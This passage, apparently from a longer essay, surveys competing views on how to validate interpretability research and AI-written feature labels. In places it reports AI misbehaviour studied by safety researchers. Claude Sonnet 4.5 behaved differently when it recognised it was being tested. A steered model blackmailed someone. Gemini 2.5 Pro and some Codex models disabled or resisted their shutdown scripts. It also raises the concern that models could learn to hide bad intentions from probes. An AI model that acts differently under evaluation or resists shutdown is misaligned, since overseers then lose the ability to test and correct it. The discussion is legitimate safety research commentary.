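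A practical success can also count in favour of a method that failed other checks. After the talk, the computer scientist Martin Wattenberg told Marks that researchers had used saliency maps to notice that some of their images had the labels written in them. Marks hadn't looked into the story. If it is right, the maps helped people find a flaw in the data, even though some kinds of map look much the same for an untrained network as for a trained one.

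### DeepMind's two-week rule

Google DeepMind's interpretability team wants measurable tasks to guide which research people do, as well as which results they believe. In December 2025 it announced that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team tells researchers to choose a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would help the arrival of human-level AI go well, and then find a proxy task that tracks this goal and can be measured on today's models. Success on a good proxy task would convince you that you had made progress towards the goal. The team says this is very close to Marks's downstream task, but it thinks his version ensures that an insight is true, not that it is important.

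The team drew this lesson from its own work on SAEs. For much of 2024, it measured progress by how accurately an SAE could reconstruct activations with a given number of active features. The error went down, but nobody knew how much that mattered. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) wrote that he had learned little from the first half of 2024. The team learned much more by trying SAEs on probing and unlearning.

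The DeepMind team's main example of the new approach is a problem Anthropic had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved 0% of the time on Anthropic's existing tests, largely because it had become good at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team took the difference in activations between one prompt that suggested a test and one that suggested a real user, and subtracted this vector while the model ran. The rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. SAE features did no better than this simple vector. The DeepMind team notes that the vector might contain concepts related to misbehaviour, and so cause the misbehaviour it seems to reveal, but doubts that this happened.

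Under this scheme, a researcher may still explore out of curiosity for a set period, ideally two weeks, but then has to find a proxy task that supports the findings. The task can be chosen afterwards to fit the discovery. If no task fits, the researcher should usually move on, and should extend the deadline no more than once.

The proxy task can be quite simple. Where a project's contribution is understanding, the team accepts a non-trivial prediction that comes true, such as "intervention X will have effect Y", and cares less about comparing methods. It asks only that the prediction not be phrased purely in interpretability terms. For example, the team considers it weak evidence if a feature has some causal effect and its top examples suggest awareness of being tested. It considers it better evidence if steering with a vector made from test-related prompts makes the model blackmail someone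 more often.

Dropping the comparison with a baseline is risky for AI-written explanations. A correct prediction is weak support for a finding if someone could have made the same prediction without it, as CHIVE's transcript-only readers showed.

The post's own examples also suggest that two weeks may be too short. Lindsey's team uses objective tasks mainly as a last check and is wary of relying on them earlier. One of its projects began with the vague question of what the "Assistant" character in a chat model is. The researchers worked for a month or two without a clear goal before they found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent the character. They arrived at measurable tasks, such as making the model harder to jailbreak, only after that. DeepMind's team attributes Lindsey's success partly to unusually good research taste and early access to new models, and expects most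 readers to have neither.

A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doubted that people who consider only plans with a ten-year payoff will make discoveries like Newton's or Darwin's, since neither could have said in advance how mechanics or evolution would change the world. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small, incremental steps. The DeepMind team concedes that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs and wants some of the field to do it. But the team thinks curiosity already attracts more people to such research than the results justify, so its argument is about what the next researcher to join the field should do.

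### Decisions people would not otherwise make

Orgad, Barez and colleagues, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), propose a standard for the whole field. They call work actionable if its insights guide actions towards goals outside interpretability, and they define actions as decisions that people would not have made without the insight. They grade work on concreteness, which is how precisely it specifies the action (from "could inform safety research" to exact instructions), and on validation, which is how much evidence there is that the action helps.

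They object that researchers compare interpretability methods only with each other, which they call "grading on a curve". They want comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning, as well as checks that a result carries over to other models and random seeds and that an intervention doesn't affect unrelated abilities. When an explanation is meant to help a doctor or another user, they want experiments on whether that person makes better decisions, since earlier studies suggest that explanations don't reliably help.

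Marks mainly asks whether an insight is real, while Orgad and colleagues ask what it is useful for, and they count better performance as well as safety. Their scales are easier to satisfy than a fair fight in one respect. They rate the AlphaZero study high on both concreteness and validation, although it had no human control group. Their definition also mentions only decisions by humans, so it would not literally cover an AI agent that uses another system's finding to repair a model, though they probably did not mean to exclude that case.

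They don't ask every project to be actionable. One example they give of early work with no specific application is a 2021 paper by Geva and colleagues, which described some layers of a transformer as a kind of lookup table that stores information under keys. The paper encouraged later researchers to look for where a model stores a fact and edit it there, and working methods for this existed by 2022. A two-week deadline for showing a practical use could have ended that line of research, but a two-year deadline would not have.

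### Understanding first

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) defends the aim DeepMind gave up, which is to fully understand how neural networks work. Leo Gao works on interpretability at OpenAI and was giving his own opinion. He compares using simple tools to finding a bug by printing a program's variables one at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, and the resulting picture can be misleading. Full understanding would be like using a debugger, which shows you at once how many of your assumptions were wrong.

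His other argument is about future models. If a safety technique works but nobody knows why, nobody can tell when it will stop working. He likens using such a technique to fixing software by switching settings on and off until the problem disappears. Knowing why it works should help people predict which changes will break it.

Gao agrees that a field needs feedback, but thinks interpretability can supply its own. One of his measures, which applies directly to AI-written labels, is how well the model still performs when its activations are replaced with ones simulated from their explanations. With an SAE, this would mean rebuilding each activation from the feature values that someone would guess from the labels alone. If the labels are accurate and leave nothing out, the model should predict text almost as well as before.

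This tests a whole set of labels at once, including whether they miss something, which a steering or probing test of one feature can't do. It doesn't depend on whether a label sounds right, but it isn't a downstream task by Marks's definition, because the goal refers to explanations. It also can't show that any particular label matters to anyone, and it is extremely demanding. According to Gao, the strictest measures researchers can think of give every existing technique a score of zero, so the field has to work with weaker ones and tighten them over time.

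Gao points to progress on small circuits. The 2022 circuit for indirect object identification uses more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. His team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. He admits that the two are harder to compare because his team trains new models to be easier to interpret, while the older circuit came from an existing model.

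Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn, both at Anthropic, are more sceptical of measurement itself. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024), they argue that a young field doesn't yet know which hypotheses to consider, and that a single number can't point to one that nobody has thought of. A nineteenth-century physicist choosing between explanations of the Sun's energy would not have had nuclear fusion on the list. They also warn that researchers can carefully measure something that doesn't track the property they care about. In their own work, summary statistics made a change to dictionary training look promising, but when they inspected the features, they found that it wasn't.

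One proposed alternative to a score is the "signal of structure", a pattern so complex that it can't be chance and can't have come from anywhere except the object under study. The model for this standard is Robert Hooke's drawings of cells. Cells were so striking that his discovery would stand even if he had looked at hundreds of dull specimens and not mentioned them. Saliency maps fail this standard because the structure they show may come from the input photograph rather than the model.

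Most AI-written labels fail it too. A label is one sentence, so it has little structure, and a language model can write a fluent sentence about almost any set of snippets. The snippets may show a striking pattern, but as the experiments on random networks showed, that pattern can come from the language. Olah and Jermyn's argument therefore supports looking closely at features more than believing an AI's description of them. They also say it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with qualitative work.

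Others worry that early demands for usefulness could harm the field. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) responds to the DeepMind post. By Orgad and colleagues' summary, Bau defends curiosity because we can't yet predict which techniques will lead to useful insights. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that interpretability methods carry extra burdens but must still beat black-box methods that don't. On this view, work survives if it wins that comparison, whether or not it teaches anyone anything about the model.

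The Sonnet 4.5 case fits that description. The winning method was a subtraction, and it came with little understanding of what was happening inside the model. DeepMind's team accepts this and describes Anthropic's use of Sonnet's internals as control rather than understanding. Gao thinks such a result leaves the main job undone.

### Potts's answer to the sceptics

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts (2025) replies to people who doubt that the field is worth pursuing. He answers the objection that neural networks are too complicated to understand by arguing that they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and that biologists face a harder job without giving up. He also lists counterexamples to the claim that interpretability has improved nothing. The first is from 2013, when Zeiler and Fergus designed a record-setting image classifier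 with the help of a method for visualising what a network responds to. Later, the discovery of attention heads that continue repeated patterns led to better designs for another family of language models.

His reply works partly because he defines the field broadly, counting the informal analysis engineers do when they study why a model behaves badly. It would be strange if that analysis had never helped, but this doesn't show that labelled features or circuit descriptions have, and many sceptics have those in mind.

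Potts largely agrees with the critics on safety. When GPT-4o became extremely flattering in 2025, people noticed it from the model's behaviour, traced the causes through free-form analysis, and fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, no finding about a circuit or feature played a part. Potts wrote in August 2025 that he had no success story to point to. If his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on massive adversarial testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for the time when such testing stops working.

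The work on Sonnet 4.5 is a possible example of a useful interpretability finding, since behavioural tests had failed and changing the model's internals helped. But the researchers built their vector from two prompts they wrote themselves, so they did not need a finding about what any particular feature meant.

Potts ends by listing fields that people once considered irrelevant, including number theory before modern encryption and information theory before digital communication. This repeats the commenter's argument against Marks and has the same weakness, since it leaves out fields that stayed obscure.

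### What should change their minds

Their arguments imply different answers to what evidence should weaken each position. Only DeepMind's team says explicitly that it would welcome some of it.

| Position | Evidence that should weaken it |
|---|---|
| Marks | Findings that won fair fights often turn out to be false |
| Google DeepMind | A complex method solves an important task after simple ones have failed |
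| Orgad and colleagues | Work with no stated application leads to as many practical gains as work with one |
| Gao | Strict measures stay at zero even on very small models, while simple tools keep working on new ones |
| Olah and Jermyn | Striking patterns often turn out to come from the text or the method |
| Potts | Behavioural tests start to fail, and interpretability still doesn't help |

Researchers could settle part of the dispute by taking every feature, circuit or theory published in a given year, recording which ones came with a measured gain, and checking several years later which had held up and which had led to something useful. Orgad and colleagues cite work that traced how other researchers use interpretability papers. It found that most of the influence is conceptual and that few citations credit a change in how people train or build models, but it doesn't show whether the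 papers' findings are true.

### Full understanding or good enough tools

People who agree about all of that can still disagree about safety, because they expect different things of future models. According to the introduction to Rob Wiblin's July 2025 interview with him, Nanda thinks that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help us "muddle through", as long as other techniques fill the gaps. That is reasonable if the missing concepts are more or less random, but much less reassuring if a model has learned to hide its bad intentions among them.

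A commenter on Gao's post expects that once developers use a tool's signal to correct a model, they will be rewarding the model for hiding from the tool. The commenter thinks full understanding would be harder to hide from. Another commenter questioned whether full understanding is possible, because a person would have to take in all of a network's detail to be sure that no other part invalidates an answer. Some networks also compensate when researchers disable a part, which makes it hard to learn what that part did. This commenter added that if supporters of full understanding settle for good approximate explanations, their project becomes hard to tell apart from the pragmatic one.

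Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. DeepMind researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they stopped investigating. Another group, Palisade, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resist shutdown even with that instruction. DeepMind's simple explanation was good enough for Gemini but did not carry over to every model, which is the kind of failure Gao warns about.

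How soon advanced AI might arrive also matters. DeepMind's team gives special weight to work that could prove useful within two to five years, in case advanced AI arrives that soon. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, shares this urgency but wants more from the tools. He hopes for something like a brain scan that would very probably catch a wide range of problems in a model, and he set a goal of reliably detecting most of them by 2027. In AuditBench, white-box tools gave almost no gain on average. Natural-language autoencoders have done somewhat better since then, but they are still far from a reliable scan.

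Researchers could get direct evidence on this by repeatedly training a model against a partial tool, such as a probe for deception, and then checking whether other tools kept out of training still detected the deception. Nanda's position would look stronger if they did, while Gao's would look stronger if every partial tool stopped detecting it.

### A higher bar for AI authors

One argument for being stricter with AI-written findings is that there are so many of them. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and thinks even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more. Human researchers filter their ideas before publishing them, if only because writing a paper takes months. A labelling pipeline describes every feature it is given, so a smaller share of its claims may be right. Passing the same test would then be weaker evidence that a claim is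 right.

The number of features also makes it impossible to enforce a strict requirement everywhere. AxBench's steering test used 140 answers per concept for each method, from ten instructions at 14 strengths. Testing 30 million features that way would take 4.2 billion answers, before counting the judge's ratings or any baseline. Labels cost Paulo and colleagues a fiftieth of a cent each.

Whether to require a measured improvement has to depend on how the finding will be used. An engineer browsing labels for ideas loses little when one is wrong, and requiring a measured improvement from each label would remove most of their value. But when a company says in a safety report that a model behaved well for a particular reason, it is asking others to rely on that claim. It then seems fair to require a comparison with a simple alternative, whether a person or an AI wrote the explanation.

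Between those two cases, requiring a correct prediction is less demanding than requiring a gain on a task. AI systems can check claims as well as write them, as CHIVE's agents did. A research agent could be required to state, before it sees any result, what its explanation implies about a new case. A second agent without the explanation could predict the same case for comparison. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers already record their reasoning before each training run, so they would only need to add the prediction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites a growing call for interpretability claims that others can falsify and reproduce, and treats automated interpretability as a research programme that needs its own guardrails. If the first agent predicted correctly where the second failed, its finding would deserve some belief even if nobody had yet found a use for it.
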